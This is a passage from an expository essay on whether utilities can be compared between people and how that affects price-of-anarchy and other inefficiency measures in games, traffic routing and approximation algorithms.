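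In the game, mutual cooperation gives Row and Column 3 each, while Column's lone defection gives Row 0 and Column 5. Adding utilities therefore favours mutual cooperation, by 6 to 5. Suppose we divide Row's utilities by 3, and multiply Column's by 50 and subtract 150. Mutual cooperation then gives Row 1 and Column 0, lone defection gives Row 0 and Column 100, and the sum favours lone defection by 100 to 1. A rule that satisfies the third and fourth conditions must rank the two outcomes the same way both times, so it cannot be the sum.

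Cardinal information is lost here because expressing it takes at least three outcomes. If we have two readings from a thermometer with no known unit or zero, we can tell only which day was warmer. A third reading would let us compare two differences, but under condition 3 the ranking of x and y cannot depend on a third outcome.

That leaves two ways to keep a non-dictatorial rule that covers every list of utilities and respects unanimous preferences. We can let other outcomes matter, for example by giving everyone's worst outcome the value 0 and everyone's best the value 1. Or we can give up condition 4 and allow comparisons between people. Keeney took the second option in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*. He derived a vNM utility function for the group from individual vNM utility functions and axioms analogous to Arrow's. The group function explicitly requires comparisons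 of preference between people.

### Which comparisons support which rankings

Utilities can be comparable to different degrees. In the 1970s Sen classified these degrees by which relabellings leave the available information unchanged, and Kevin Roberts extended the classification in 1980. The more relabellings we allow, the fewer welfare rankings stay the same under all of them. In the table, a is always positive, and a subscript i marks a number that may differ from person to person.

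| What we can compare | Permitted relabelling | Rankings that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's order only | A separate increasing function for each person | Pareto comparisons, or a dictator's ranking |
| Differences within each person's life | a_i u_i + b_i | The same, if condition 3 holds |
| Levels between people | One increasing function for everybody | Maximin, leximin |
| Gains and losses between people | a u_i + b_i | Sums and weighted sums |
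| Both levels and gains between people | a u_i + b | Sums, maximin, leximin and some mixtures of them |
| Levels, gains and ratios between people | a u_i | All of these, and also sums of square roots of positive utilities |

Maximin ranks outcomes by the utility of whoever is worst off. Leximin does too, but breaks ties by the utility of the next worst off, and so on. Both require a common zero or some other way to compare people's utility levels, but we don't need to know how much better off one person is than another. In the original game, mutual cooperation has the highest minimum, 3. If we add 10 to all of Row's payoffs, the outcome where Row alone cooperates gives the players 10 and 5, so it now has the highest minimum, 5. The ranking by total utility stays the same.

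Adding utilities requires only one shared unit, because we need to compare a gain to Row with a loss to Column but do not need to know which of them is better off. If we instead multiply people's gains from a reference outcome, the ranking stays the same whatever unit we choose for each person, but multiplying gains violates condition 3.

### Harsanyi's weights

John Harsanyi seemed to have found an argument for adding up utilities that needed no common unit. His theorem, published in 1955, has three premises. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the vNM conditions. So do society's. And if everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too. It follows that there are numbers w_1, …, w_n and c such that society's vNM utility is

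W = w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2 + … + w_n u_n + c

If society also prefers whatever everybody prefers, we can choose weights that are never negative and not all zero. A slightly stronger Pareto condition makes every weight positive.

By the third premise, society's utility for a lottery depends only on the list of individual utilities that the lottery gives. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility lies halfway between their utilities for the two lotteries, and so does society's. A biased coin gives the corresponding weighted average. For this to hold for all such mixtures, society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant, so the premises exclude maximin and the product of utilities.

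However, the theorem does not determine the weights, which depend on the units of utility. If Row's utilities have weight w in the sum and we multiply them by a, Row's weight must become w/a to keep society's preferences the same. A weight of 1 therefore has no meaning until we specify the unit of Row's utility.

In the game, let Column's weight be 1 and Row's weight be w. Society prefers mutual cooperation to Row's lone defection when 3w + 3 is more than 5w, or when w is below 1.5. This is the same threshold as for a, because tripling Row's weight changes the sum exactly as tripling Row's utilities does. Every positive value of w satisfies Harsanyi's premises, so the price of anarchy can be anything from 3 up to, but not including, 5.

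This does not contradict Sen's result, because Harsanyi considers one fixed set of preferences. When we relabel Row's utilities, we can adjust Row's weight to compensate. Sen's rules have to work for every list of utility functions, and a rule that always used equal weights could not make this adjustment. Harsanyi thought we could settle the weights by imagining ourselves in other people's positions, with their tastes. If people can do this reliably, they already have the exchange rate between different people's utilities.

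Bargaining theory offers another source of weights. *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (Shapley, 1967) argues that bargaining makes utility differences comparable, since negotiators have to decide how badly they want things as well as what they want. In Shapley's theory, an outcome can be the value of a game only if some scaling factors for the players' utilities make it efficient and equitable. In the original game, mutual cooperation meets this condition with equal factors, because it has the highest total and divides it evenly. If we triple Row's payoffs, a factor of 1/3 for Row undoes the change.

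Shapley's factors therefore solve the formal problem of the unit, but they are derived from what the players can achieve in a particular game. Saying that they also show whose gains matter more would be a further claim. A hungry person who accepts a bad deal reveals a weak bargaining position, but most of us would not give their hunger less weight for that reason.

### Counting noticeable differences

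Edgeworth's axiom about pleasure suggests a unit that does not depend on bargaining power. Suppose Row notices any difference in vNM utility of more than 0.5, while Column notices only differences of more than 1. If we count utility in noticeable steps, Row's payoffs double and Column's stay the same, so a = 2 and the price of anarchy is 10/3.

In 1952 Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz built a welfare function on the idea that each person can tell only a finite number of levels apart, and that moving anyone up one level counts equally. Osborne regarded their approach as a fallacy and referred readers to page 347 of Luce and Raiffa's book.

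The number of differences a person can notice does not establish how much that person cares about them. Suppose two friends are choosing a bottle of wine, and one can distinguish fifty grades between the worst bottle on the list and the best, while the other can distinguish only five. Counting grades gives the first friend's preference for the best bottle over the worst ten times the weight of the second's, though the second may care just as much about the choice. Experiments might establish how many grades each friend can distinguish, but they could not show that every grade deserves the same weight.

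Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa revived the approach in 2019 and tried to base it on what consumers choose. They start from the premise that indifference is often intransitive. In an example Ng uses, you may be indifferent between 2 and 1.9 spoons of sugar in your coffee, and between 1.9 and 1.8, but still prefer 2 to 1.8. Such a person prefers one bundle of goods to another only if its utility is higher by more than some threshold δ_i.

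Argenziano and Gilboa's crucial axiom, Consistency, applies when one person's bundle changes and everybody else's stays fixed. If that person prefers the change, so does society, and if that person cannot tell the difference, society is indifferent. It follows that one noticeable step for Ana and one noticeable step for Ben both move society by one step. Social welfare is therefore

W = u_1/δ_1 + u_2/δ_2 + … + u_n/δ_n

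This formula removes the arbitrary unit. If we multiply Ana's utilities by 3, her threshold also triples, and u/δ stays the same. Argenziano and Gilboa call their result weighted utilitarianism, while Ng calls the similar result he published in 1975 unweighted. Ng points out that the two differ only in how they scale utilities, because he sets everybody's threshold to 1 from the start.

Ng's axioms differ from Argenziano and Gilboa's more than their conclusions do. Under Ng's 1975 axiom, roughly, society should prefer x to y if at least half of the people prefer x and nobody prefers y. Argenziano and Gilboa object that this lets society take things from people who do not notice. If one cent passes from Ben to Ana and only Ana can tell, they think that approving the transfer involves a feeling of deception. Ng replies that the transfer would also count as an improvement under their own formula,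 and that it is desirable if it has no costs or side effects. He adds that his axiom does not support a scheme in which everybody gives Ana an unnoticed cent and she becomes rich, because only one person would be noticeably better off.

The axiom of Consistency also has a narrow scope, because it assumes that people care only about their own bundles and that we can change one person's bundle without affecting anybody else. This can hold for bread but not for a mayor, because all voters get the same one. It also fails for Row and Column, since moving from any cell to another changes both payoffs. Ng proposes holding other people's utility levels fixed instead of their bundles. He concedes that consumer data would then be insufficient, and that even for private goods, market data are usually too coarse and experiments may be necessary.

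Ng finds it compelling to treat noticeable steps equally, and someone who agrees with him has a common unit, at least in principle. But that unit is not available for a bound that starts from vNM preferences. The vNM conditions imply that indifference is transitive, so a person who satisfies them exactly can detect every difference in utility, however small, and has no threshold of noticeability to serve as the unit.

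### What agreement between people shows

People may already know the exchange rate between their utilities and use it every day, as when one spouse gives up an evening out because staying in "means more" to the other. The economist Ian Little argued that only someone who doubted the existence of other minds could object to such judgements. He reasoned that if a man's behaviour is evidence that he has a mind, it is also evidence that he is happy, so we can say he is happier than someone who is miserable.

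Osborne thinks that many everyday comparisons are figures of speech. Suppose we have a book and a recording to give away, and we say that Jones likes the book more than Smith does. To give them wisely, we only need to know that Jones prefers the book to the recording and that Smith prefers the recording to the book, and each of these facts is about one person.

This works when there is a gift for each friend, but it is less convincing when there is only one ballet ticket. Osborne answers that we give people a roughly balanced sequence of gifts over time and try to reach a high place in each person's own ranking. Yet we need a standard for what counts as balanced. If we use money or the number of gifts, we avoid comparing utilities, but if we use how much the gifts mean to each friend, we are comparing utilities again. The account also does not help a doctor who has one dose of painkiller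 and two patients.

Narens and Luce ask what everyday agreement could prove when people compare their utilities. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a utility scale and a mental model of the other's. They agree completely if they always give the same answer to questions such as "Does the book mean more to Ana than the concert means to Ben?"

Suppose Ana's utility for the book is 6 and Ben's utility for the concert is 4. If each models the other correctly on these scales, both will say that the book means more to Ana than the concert does to Ben. But suppose Ana doubles all of Ben's utilities in her model of him, and Ben halves all of Ana's in his model of her. Ana then compares her 6 with 8, and Ben compares 3 with his 4, so they still agree, but now both say that the concert means more to Ben.

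Narens and Luce prove that, for any increasing function g, Ana and Ben will agree about everything if Ana applies g to Ben's utilities and Ben applies the inverse of g to Ana's. Narens and Luce then suppose that Ana and Ben can also agree on which of two pairs of gifts would do more good in total. If both decide this by adding utilities, g has to be linear (under technical assumptions about the range of the utilities), but every increasing linear function still works. So even if two people agree on every such comparison, the unit they share may be arbitrary.

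Narens and Luce found that an unusual formula for combining utilities, x + y + x²y², would force each person's model to match the other's scale exactly, but they doubt that this solves the problem. Relabelling both people's scales together can leave every comparison between Ana and Ben unchanged and still change which pairs of gifts the formula ranks higher, so the ranking depends on the arbitrary numbers we started with.

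They suspect that couples and friends reach agreement through their shared history. One person may have proposed an exchange rate early on and the other accepted it, and a different order of experiences might have led them to a different rate. They suggest testing this with three people who have come to agree in separate pairs. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that Ana's gain means more to her than Ben's does to him, and Ben and Cleo agree that Ben's gain means more to him than Cleo's does to her. If utilities were comparable, Ana and Cleo should agree that Ana's gain means more than Cleo's. In the linear case, the exchange rate between Ana and Cleo must equal the Ana–Ben rate multiplied by the Ben–Cleo rate, as with currencies.

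Narens and Luce predicted that independently formed pairs would usually fail this test, but they didn't run it. Their evidence was the common experience of introducing two good friends to each other and finding that they don't get along as expected. That is weak evidence, since friends can clash for many reasons unrelated to exchange rates. Their proofs are more persuasive, because they show that agreement between two people can never establish that their utilities are comparable.

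### Luce's absolute scales

A quarter of a century later, Luce himself suggested that true comparisons might be possible after all, at least for most people. Luce (2010), in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility for 2 of 3 types of people*, adds information about what it is worth to receive two things together, such as a steak and a can of soup. Write x ⊕ y for receiving both. His utility functions satisfy

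U(x ⊕ y) = U(x) + U(y) + δU(x)U(y)

where δ is now a person's type and can be 0, 1 or −1. If δ is 0, utilities simply add up, and we can change their unit as usual. In the other two cases we cannot. If we double U, the first two terms double but the product quadruples, and the formula no longer holds. With his other assumptions about gambles, Luce obtains a scale with no freedom left, which he calls absolute. He then proposes, as a hypothesis, that x means as much to Ana as y means to Ben if the two absolute utilities are equal.

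We can find out people's types by offering them gambles. One of Luce's examples is a choice between an even chance of 160 or 50 and an even chance of 140 or 70. Both gambles are worth 105 on average, but the first is riskier. Someone who prefers the safer gamble has type −1, someone who prefers the riskier one has type 1, and someone who is indifferent has type 0. Luce put himself in type −1. He polled audiences at three talks, where most of the academics seemed to be of that type too and very few, if any, were of type 0. These polls were informal, and he asked for serious data.

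For type −1, utility can never exceed 1, however much a person receives. For money, the function could be U(x) = 1 − e^(−kx), where a larger k means more caution about gambles. Suppose Ana's k is 0.01 and Ben's is 0.001. Ana's utility reaches one half at about 69 euros and Ben's at about 693, so by Luce's definition 69 euros mean as much to Ana as 693 do to Ben, solely because their attitudes to risk differ.

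The absolute scale is also partly a convention. In the first version of the formula, the coefficient δ can be any number, and its unit is the reciprocal of the unit of utility. Luce then multiplies each person's utility by the absolute value of that person's coefficient, which leaves only the coefficient's sign in the formula. This is like recording each car's speed as a fraction of its own top speed. The resulting numbers have no arbitrary unit, but two cars at 0.5 may be travelling at very different speeds. To compare people's utilities using Luce's numbers, we would have to assume that the upper limit of utility is equally good for everyone of type −1, and people's choices are no evidence for that.

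### Real changes and changes of label

Several philosophers and economists have objected that our freedom to relabel utilities does not by itself show that comparisons of utility between people have no content. Michael Morreau and John Weymark argued in 2016 that Sen's framework fails to distinguish two kinds of change. If Row's utilities go from 3, 0, 5 and 1 to 9, 0, 15 and 3, we may have switched to a smaller unit, or Row's well-being at stake may really have tripled, as in Jevons's case of a mind more susceptible to everything in the same proportion. Sen's fourth condition requires society to ignore the change in both cases.

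The social ranking should ignore a change of unit, but this doesn't mean it should ignore a change in well-being that happens to produce the same numbers. A post office may charge more for a parcel of 9 kilograms than for one of 3 kilograms, even though the kilogram is a convention, as long as the charge for a given parcel stays the same if the office starts weighing in pounds. Morreau and Weymark therefore let the social ranking depend on the scales as well as the numbers, and require it to stay the same when both change together. In *Ethics Without Numbers*, the philosopher Jacob Nebel goes further and replaces the numbers with the levels of well-being they represent.

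The fact that everyone's unit of utility is a convention does not imply that nobody's gain is larger than anybody else's. The lengths of two planks are comparable even if one carpenter uses inches and the other uses centimetres. Someone who denies that utilities are comparable needs another reason, such as Robbins's claim that we have no way to check the comparisons. Someone who accepts the comparisons can reject Sen's fourth condition and so avoid the conclusion that there must be a dictator.

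But we can compare the planks by laying them side by side, and the objection includes no similar procedure for people. In a model that contains only preferences, the tables with a = 1 and a = 3 describe the same two players, who would make the same choices in every situation. If Row's stakes really are three times as large in one case, that fact is missing from the model. To decide between a price of anarchy of 3 and one of 3.75, we would have to add it or adopt a rule that computes each player's unit from the preferences.

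## The arbitrary zero: harmless for rankings, fatal for ratios

Suppose Row and Column agree that one unit of Row's utility counts as much as one unit of Column's. Mutual cooperation is then the best outcome, with a total of 6, and mutual defection has a total of 2. The ratio of these totals gives a price of anarchy of 3, but it still depends on an arbitrary choice, because the zero of each player's scale can be set anywhere. Luce and Raiffa were right that this does no harm to choices and rankings, but they wrote four decades before anyone defined the price of anarchy. Gonczarowski and Segev observe that the zero is a real concern for inefficiency bounds.

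### Where the constant cancels

Add a constant K to all of Row's payoffs. If Column cooperates, Row now compares 5 + K with 3 + K, and K cancels. It also cancels when Row compares lotteries. If outcome j has probability p_j, then

Σ p_j (u_j + K) = Σ p_j u_j + K

because the probabilities add up to 1. Every lottery's expected utility rises by the same amount, so Row makes the same choices as before. The shift therefore changes neither the Nash equilibria, including those in which players randomise, nor the Pareto frontier. As we have seen, it also leaves rankings by total utility unchanged.

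Some measures of size also stay the same when we add a constant to every payoff. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) uses the standard notion of an ε-equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than ε by changing only their own action. Mutual cooperation is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 2, since either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting. If we add 100 to every payoff, either player could go from 103 to 105, so the possible gain is still 2.

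### What a shift does to a ratio

Let W* be the highest total utility available to n people and W the total at the worst equilibrium, with W* greater than W. If we add K to everybody's utility, the price of anarchy becomes

r = (W* + nK) / (W + nK) = 1 + (W* − W) / (W + nK)

In the last fraction, the numerator is the welfare lost at the equilibrium, which does not depend on K. The denominator is the welfare that remains, and we can make it any positive number we like. A large K pushes the ratio towards 1. As K falls towards −W/n, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the ratio grows without limit. To get a particular value of r above 1, we choose

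K = (W* − rW) / (n(r − 1))

The equilibrium total is then (W* − W)/(r − 1), which is positive, so r is a ratio of two positive numbers.

In the game between Row and Column, the formula becomes r = 1 + 2/(1 + K):

| K | Total under mutual cooperation | Total under mutual defection | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 206 | 202 | 1.02 |
| 11.5 | 29 | 25 | 1.16 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
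| −0.9 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 21 |

The prisoner's dilemma looks about as efficient as the auctions with a price of anarchy of 1.16 when K = 11.5, but disastrously inefficient when K = −0.9. The players have the same preferences in every row of the table and lose the same 4 units by defecting.

With money, the choice of K has a meaning. If the payoffs are in thousands of euros and each player already has 100,000 euros in the bank, then K = 0 describes their winnings and K = 100 describes their final wealth. They leave with a third of the winnings they could have had, and 98 per cent of the wealth. Both statements are true, and we can discuss which one matters. With vNM utilities, K = 0 and K = 100 represent the same preferences, so we have no basis for choosing between the two ratios.

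The problem is worse for an inefficiency bound, because it must hold for a whole class of games. If a class contains a game with an inefficient equilibrium and every shifted version of that game, no finite bound can hold for the class, because some shift will push the ratio above any proposed limit. A theorem can avoid this by requiring utilities to be non-negative. In our game, that would rule out negative values of K, and the price of anarchy would be at most 3. But any finite game meets this requirement after a large enough shift, so the bound depends on a restriction on where we put the zero, not on the players' preferences.

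The table uses the same K for both players, so the ratio is undefined even under what the literature calls full cardinal comparability, where everyone shares one unit and one zero but both are arbitrary. We therefore cannot say that the two players together get a third of the available welfare.

Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) write in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* that almost all analyses of the price of anarchy assume full comparability. Taken literally, that assumption is too weak for a ratio because it doesn't fix a zero. Their own framework sets the zero by first subtracting each player's utility at a baseline outcome. Ratios of costs have the same weakness. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Invariant Price of Anarchy* that adding a fixed delay to every route through a road network brings the ratio closer to 1 without changing how anybody drives.

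### Differences and ratios of differences

The loss W* − W is 4 whatever K is, so a difference does not require a zero point. But its size depends on the unit, and measuring both players' utilities in units a third of the size makes the loss 12. Gonczarowski and Segev define their inefficiency measure as a difference from the best outcome, so they only need to fix the unit.

We can remove the unit by dividing one difference by another. When only Column defects, total utility is 5, so the loss is 1. Mutual defection therefore loses four times as much welfare as Column's lone defection. If we replace total utility W by aW + b, b cancels when we subtract and a cancels when we divide, as with the temperature rises in Fahrenheit and Celsius.

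But this comparison needs a third outcome, because the best outcome and the equilibrium give only a single difference and nothing to divide it by. Someone has to choose that third outcome, and a common choice is the worst one. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) defines a decision maker's choice as nearly optimal if the utility it forgoes is at most a fraction ε of the gap between the decision maker's best and worst outcomes. If we apply this to total utility in our game, the gap is 6 − 2 = 4. Column's lone defection loses a quarter of the gap, and mutual defection loses all of it.

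A ratio of differences does not depend on the unit or zero of an existing welfare scale, but it does not help us build that scale from two separate utilities. If we triple only Row's payoffs, the best total is 15, mutual defection totals 4, and Column's lone defection totals 5. The loss from mutual defection is then 11 and the loss from Column's lone defection is 10, so the first is 1.1 times the second instead of four times.

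### By what factor could everyone gain?

We can also do without the common unit and keep the zero. To do this, we stop adding utilities and ask by what factor everyone could gain at once. Aumann and Dombb (2010), in *Pareto efficiency and approximate pareto efficiency in routing and load balancing games*, used this factor to measure how far equilibria are from Pareto efficiency. Suppose an outcome gives people the positive utilities u_1, …, u_n. For any alternative v, we compute each person's quotient v_i/u_i and keep the smallest, since everybody gains at least that much. The measure is the highest value this smallest quotient can reach:

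factor = max over v of min(v_1/u_1, …, v_n/u_n)

A factor of 1 means that no alternative would make everybody better off.

If Row and Column move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, both go from 1 to 3, and no other outcome or lottery does better for whoever gains less, so the factor is 3. Multiplying Row's payoffs by 99 turns Row's quotient from 3/1 into 297/99, which still equals 3. The unit cancels because we divide each person's utility by that same person's utility. Shifting the payoffs, however, changes the factor. Adding 100 to every payoff lowers it to 103/101, or about 1.02, and subtracting 0.9 instead raises it to 2.1/0.1 = 21.

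Legrand and Touati (2007), in *How to measure efficiency?*, had already discussed this measure under the name "selfishness degradation factor", as an alternative to the price of anarchy. In one of their examples, several users share a computing system. One user could complete M units of work with the whole system, while each of the others could complete only 1. With three users and M = 100, an equal split lets them complete 33.3, 0.33 and 0.33 units, or 34 in total. Giving everything to the first user would yield 100, so the ratio is 2.94, even though under the equal split nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Legrand and Touati concluded that we should measure the distance to the Pareto frontier rather than to one point on it.

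The example also shows how much the unit matters. If we count the first user's work in hundreds, each user has 1/3, every complete division of the system has a total of 1, and the ratio falls from 2.94 to 1. The factor by which everyone could gain at once is 1 on both scales. That factor can be higher in other systems. *Non-Cooperative Scheduling of Multiple Bag-of-Task Applications* (2007) describes shared systems in which selfish users end up with less than half of what they could all have at the same time.

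The factor can never exceed the price of anarchy. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz 2019) gives a short proof. If an outcome has a fraction α of the highest possible total utility, no alternative can multiply everybody's utility by more than 1/α, because that would also multiply the total by more than 1/α and push it above the maximum. The proof works whatever unit we choose for each person. We found that rescaling Row's payoffs can produce any price of anarchy from 3 up to almost 5, and none of these is below the factor, which is 3.

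The lowest of these prices of anarchy equals the factor. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that this always happens in a game with a single equilibrium and positive equilibrium utilities, if lotteries over outcomes are available. The factor is then the price of anarchy under the units that make the equilibrium look best.

Aziz recommends approximate Pareto efficiency as a guarantee that involves no comparison between people. The guarantee does not require a common unit of utility. But he notes that his definition is for positive utilities, and vNM preferences do not determine which utilities are positive.

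#### The price of giving up the common unit

The factor can miss inefficiencies that the price of anarchy detects. In one example, four computing jobs each choose one of two identical machines. Two jobs take 2 hours and two take 1 hour, and each job's cost is the total running time on its machine. If the long jobs share one machine and the short jobs share the other, a long job that switched would still face a total of 4 hours, so nobody gains by moving. The busier machine runs for 4 hours, but both machines would finish in 3 if each had one long and one short job. The price of anarchy, measured by the busier machine's running time, is therefore 4/3. But the better schedule would raise each short job's cost from 2 hours to 3, so not everyone would gain and the factor is 1.

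Kleiman (2011), in *Packing, Scheduling and Covering Problems in a Game-Theoretic Perspective*, reports that Aumann and Dombb proved a factor of 1, meaning that no other schedule would benefit all the jobs, for every equilibrium on identical machines, and also on machines that differ only in speed, as long as jobs do not randomise. Kleiman also studied machines on which a job's running time can vary arbitrarily between machines. With three or more such machines, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even among equilibria with a factor of 1.

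The factor is even less informative about voting. Suppose a town of 10,000 people elects a mayor whom one voter likes best and everybody else detests. That voter cannot gain from any change, so the factor is 1. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) mentions a variant, the factor by which one person could gain without anybody else losing. In our game, a lottery with a 1/3 chance of mutual cooperation and a 2/3 chance of Row's lone defection gives Column 1, the same as mutual defection, and gives Row 13/3, so the variant is 4.33 rather than 3. In the town, however, the variant is still 1, because replacing the mayor would hurt the one supporter. To weigh the other 9,999 voters' losses against the supporter's gain, we would need a common unit.

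The following table shows how four measures of the loss from mutual defection respond to each kind of relabelling:

| Measure | Original payoffs | Both players' payoffs tripled | Only Row's payoffs tripled | 100 added to all payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of anarchy | 3 | 3 | 3.75 | 1.02 |
| Loss in total utility | 4 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| That loss divided by the loss when only Column defects | 4 | 4 | 1.1 | 4 |
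| Factor by which both could gain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.02 |

Preferences over lotteries are the same in every column, and none of the four measures stays the same throughout.

### Vertex covers and independent sets

Computer scientists encountered the problem of the zero in their work on approximation algorithms, which does not involve anyone's utility. Many optimisation problems are too hard to solve exactly in a reasonable time, so researchers look for fast algorithms that find solutions close to the best one. They usually measure closeness by the approximation ratio, which compares the value of the solution found with that of the best solution.

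In a network of points, some of them joined by lines, a vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line. An independent set is a set of points no two of which are joined. If we remove a vertex cover, no line can have both ends among the remaining points, so they form an independent set. Likewise, removing an independent set leaves a vertex cover. Finding the smallest vertex cover is therefore the same task as finding the largest independent set.

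Suppose the network consists of 100 points joined in 50 separate pairs. The smallest cover has 50 points, one from each pair, and the other 50 points form the largest independent set. An algorithm finds a cover of 90 points, which leaves an independent set of 10. This cover is 90/50 = 1.8 times the size of the smallest one, but the independent set is smaller than the largest one by a factor of 50/10 = 5. A cover that contains all 100 points has a ratio of only 2, although it leaves an empty independent set.

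The choice of zero affects what computer scientists can prove. Simple, fast algorithms always find a vertex cover at most twice as large as necessary, but no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the largest independent set unless P = NP, which would mean that many problems that seem hard have fast solutions.

The size of the independent set is 100 minus the size of the cover. Subtracting from 100 reverses the scale and moves its zero. The new zero changes the ratio, but the difference from the best solution is 40 points in both problems. *Efficient parameterized approximation* (2025) includes a general version of this observation. If an algorithm's cover exceeds the smallest one by at most *k* points, the remaining independent set falls short of the largest one by at most *k* points.

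We can do the same to Row and Column by recording how far each of them falls short of 5, the highest payoff in the game. Each player's shortfall is then 2 under mutual cooperation and 4 under mutual defection. Mutual cooperation has the lowest total shortfall of any outcome, so the price of anarchy is 8/4 = 2. It was 3 when we used the payoffs themselves.

#### Measuring from the worst solution

In 1981, Eitan Zemel argued that a measure of a solution's quality should not change when we restate a problem in an equivalent form. Demange and Paschos (1996), in *On an approximation measure founded on the links between optimization and polynomial approximation theory*, took up this aim. They treated problems as equivalent if, for example, the objective of one is a shifted or rescaled version of the other's, and looked for a ratio that respects this equivalence. The resulting measure is the differential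 approximation ratio:

differential ratio = (worst value − value found) / (worst value − best value)

The ratio (worst − achieved)/(worst − best) equals 1 for the best solution and 0 for the worst. In the network of 100 points, the worst cover contains all of them, so a cover of 90 points scores (100 − 90)/(100 − 50) = 0.2. The worst independent set is empty, so an independent set of 10 points also scores (0 − 10)/(0 − 50) = 0.2.

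But we now have to know the worst solution, which can be hard to find. *Parameterized (in)approximability of subset problems* (2013) gives the example of finding the smallest independent set to which we cannot add another point. The worst solution to this problem is the largest independent set in the network, so we would have to solve one hard problem exactly to measure our progress on another.

Another difficulty with the differential ratio is that it depends on how bad the worst outcome is. Mutual defection has the lowest total utility in our game, so its differential ratio is (2 − 2)/(2 − 6) = 0, the lowest possible score. Suppose Row has a third action, burning down the building, which gives both players −10 whatever Column does. Row would never choose it, and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. But the worst total is now −20, so the score for mutual defection rises to (−20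 − 2)/(−20 − 6) = 0.85. The ordinary price of anarchy stays at 3, since neither the best outcome nor the equilibrium has changed.

### What play leaves out

All the calculations so far assume that we know each player's preferences over every outcome. We learn less from only watching the game, because Row chooses Row's own action but not Column's. If Row always defects, we can infer that Row prefers 5 to 3 and 1 to 0, but not that Row prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, because Row cannot move from one to the other alone.

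To see how much this matters, subtract 4 from each player's payoff whenever the other player cooperates:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row still gains 2 by defecting if Column cooperates and 1 if Column defects, and the same is true for Column, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. But it now gives both players their highest payoff. Their combined payoff is 2, the highest possible, compared with 1 when only one player defects and −2 when both cooperate. The price of anarchy has fallen from 3 to 1, even though neither player's behavior has changed.

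Candogan and colleagues describe what such an observer can learn by drawing a game as a network. Each point is an outcome, and a line joins two outcomes if a single player can move between them. The number on the line is that player's gain from moving. Our game has four points and four lines, with gains of 2, 2, 1 and 1. Both versions of the game have these same four gains, which determine the equilibria. No line joins mutual cooperation to mutual defection, because both players would have to move.

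Candogan and colleagues call the part of the payoffs that does not appear in this network the nonstrategic component. It is a player's average payoff over that player's own actions, calculated separately for each choice the others could make. Row's average is (3 + 5)/2 = 4 if Column cooperates and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 if Column defects, so Row's nonstrategic component depends only on what Column does. Subtracting each player's averages from that player's payoffs leaves both with −1 under mutual cooperation and 0.5 under mutual defection, and mutual defection then has the highest total. Changing the nonstrategic component does not move a game's Nash equilibria, but it can greatly change how good they are. Candogan and colleagues show that such a change can make the equilibria coincide with the game's Pareto optimal outcomes.

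Adding the same K to every payoff also changes only the nonstrategic component, but it leaves all preferences unchanged, so a good inefficiency measure should ignore it. Subtracting 4 only when the other player cooperates reverses Row's preference for mutual cooperation over mutual defection. A measure that ignored this change would have to give mutual defection the same score whether it is the best outcome for both players or leaves both worse off than mutual cooperation.

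The term "strategic equivalence" can obscure this distinction because it has two meanings. Gonczarowski and Segev use it for games that differ only in which vNM utility function represents each player's preferences, and they want inefficiency to be the same in all such games. Candogan and colleagues use it for games with the same gains from individual moves, and the equilibria of such games can differ in efficiency.

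Suppose Row and Column share a kitchen, and cooperating means cleaning it. In the original game, each dislikes cleaning but benefits when the other does it. In the altered game, they still dislike cleaning, but neither benefits when the other cleans, perhaps because they can't stand the smell of the cleaning product. The kitchen stays dirty in both games, so a visitor who sees it cannot tell whether anything has gone wrong.

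## Bounds measured in minutes, money or physical resources

The best-known inefficiency bounds avoid an arbitrary unit and zero point because they measure something other than preferences. Traffic bounds are in minutes and auction bounds are in money. The size of a minute or a euro does not depend on anyone's tastes, and neither does what counts as zero. These quantities may not, however, measure welfare.

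### Two roads and the 4/3 bound

Pigou described a version of the standard traffic example in 1920. Many drivers want to get from one town to another, and each makes up a negligible share of the traffic. The highway always takes an hour. The shortcut takes x hours if a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes 15 minutes with a quarter of the traffic and an hour with all of it. Since the shortcut is never slower than the highway, in equilibrium everybody takes it and drives for an hour.

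If only a share x took the shortcut, the average driving time would be

x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = 1 − x + x²

The average travel time is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3. Half the drivers would still spend an hour on the road and the other half 30 minutes, so nobody would have a longer trip than at the equilibrium.

Roughgarden and Tardos proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (2001) that total driving time in equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum if the delay on each road is ax + b, where x is the traffic on that road and neither a nor b is negative. The theorem holds for networks of any layout, with any number of starting points and destinations.

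The proof builds the best traffic pattern in two halves. Let f be the equilibrium traffic on a road. The total driving time in equilibrium, C, is the sum of af² + bf over all roads.

1. Put half the equilibrium traffic, f/2, on every road. An extra driver on a road now adds 2a(f/2) + b = af + b to the total, counting that driver's own delay and the slowdown for everyone else. This is exactly the delay on the road in equilibrium. Equilibrium drivers already choose the routes with the lowest delay, so the half-sized traffic uses the routes where an extra driver adds least. No other way of routing half the drivers has a lower total.
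2. The total driving time of this half is the sum of af²/4 + bf/2, which is at least C/4.
3. The other half of the drivers still have to travel. Extra drivers never become cheaper to add as traffic grows, so this half adds at least its equilibrium driving time, C/2.

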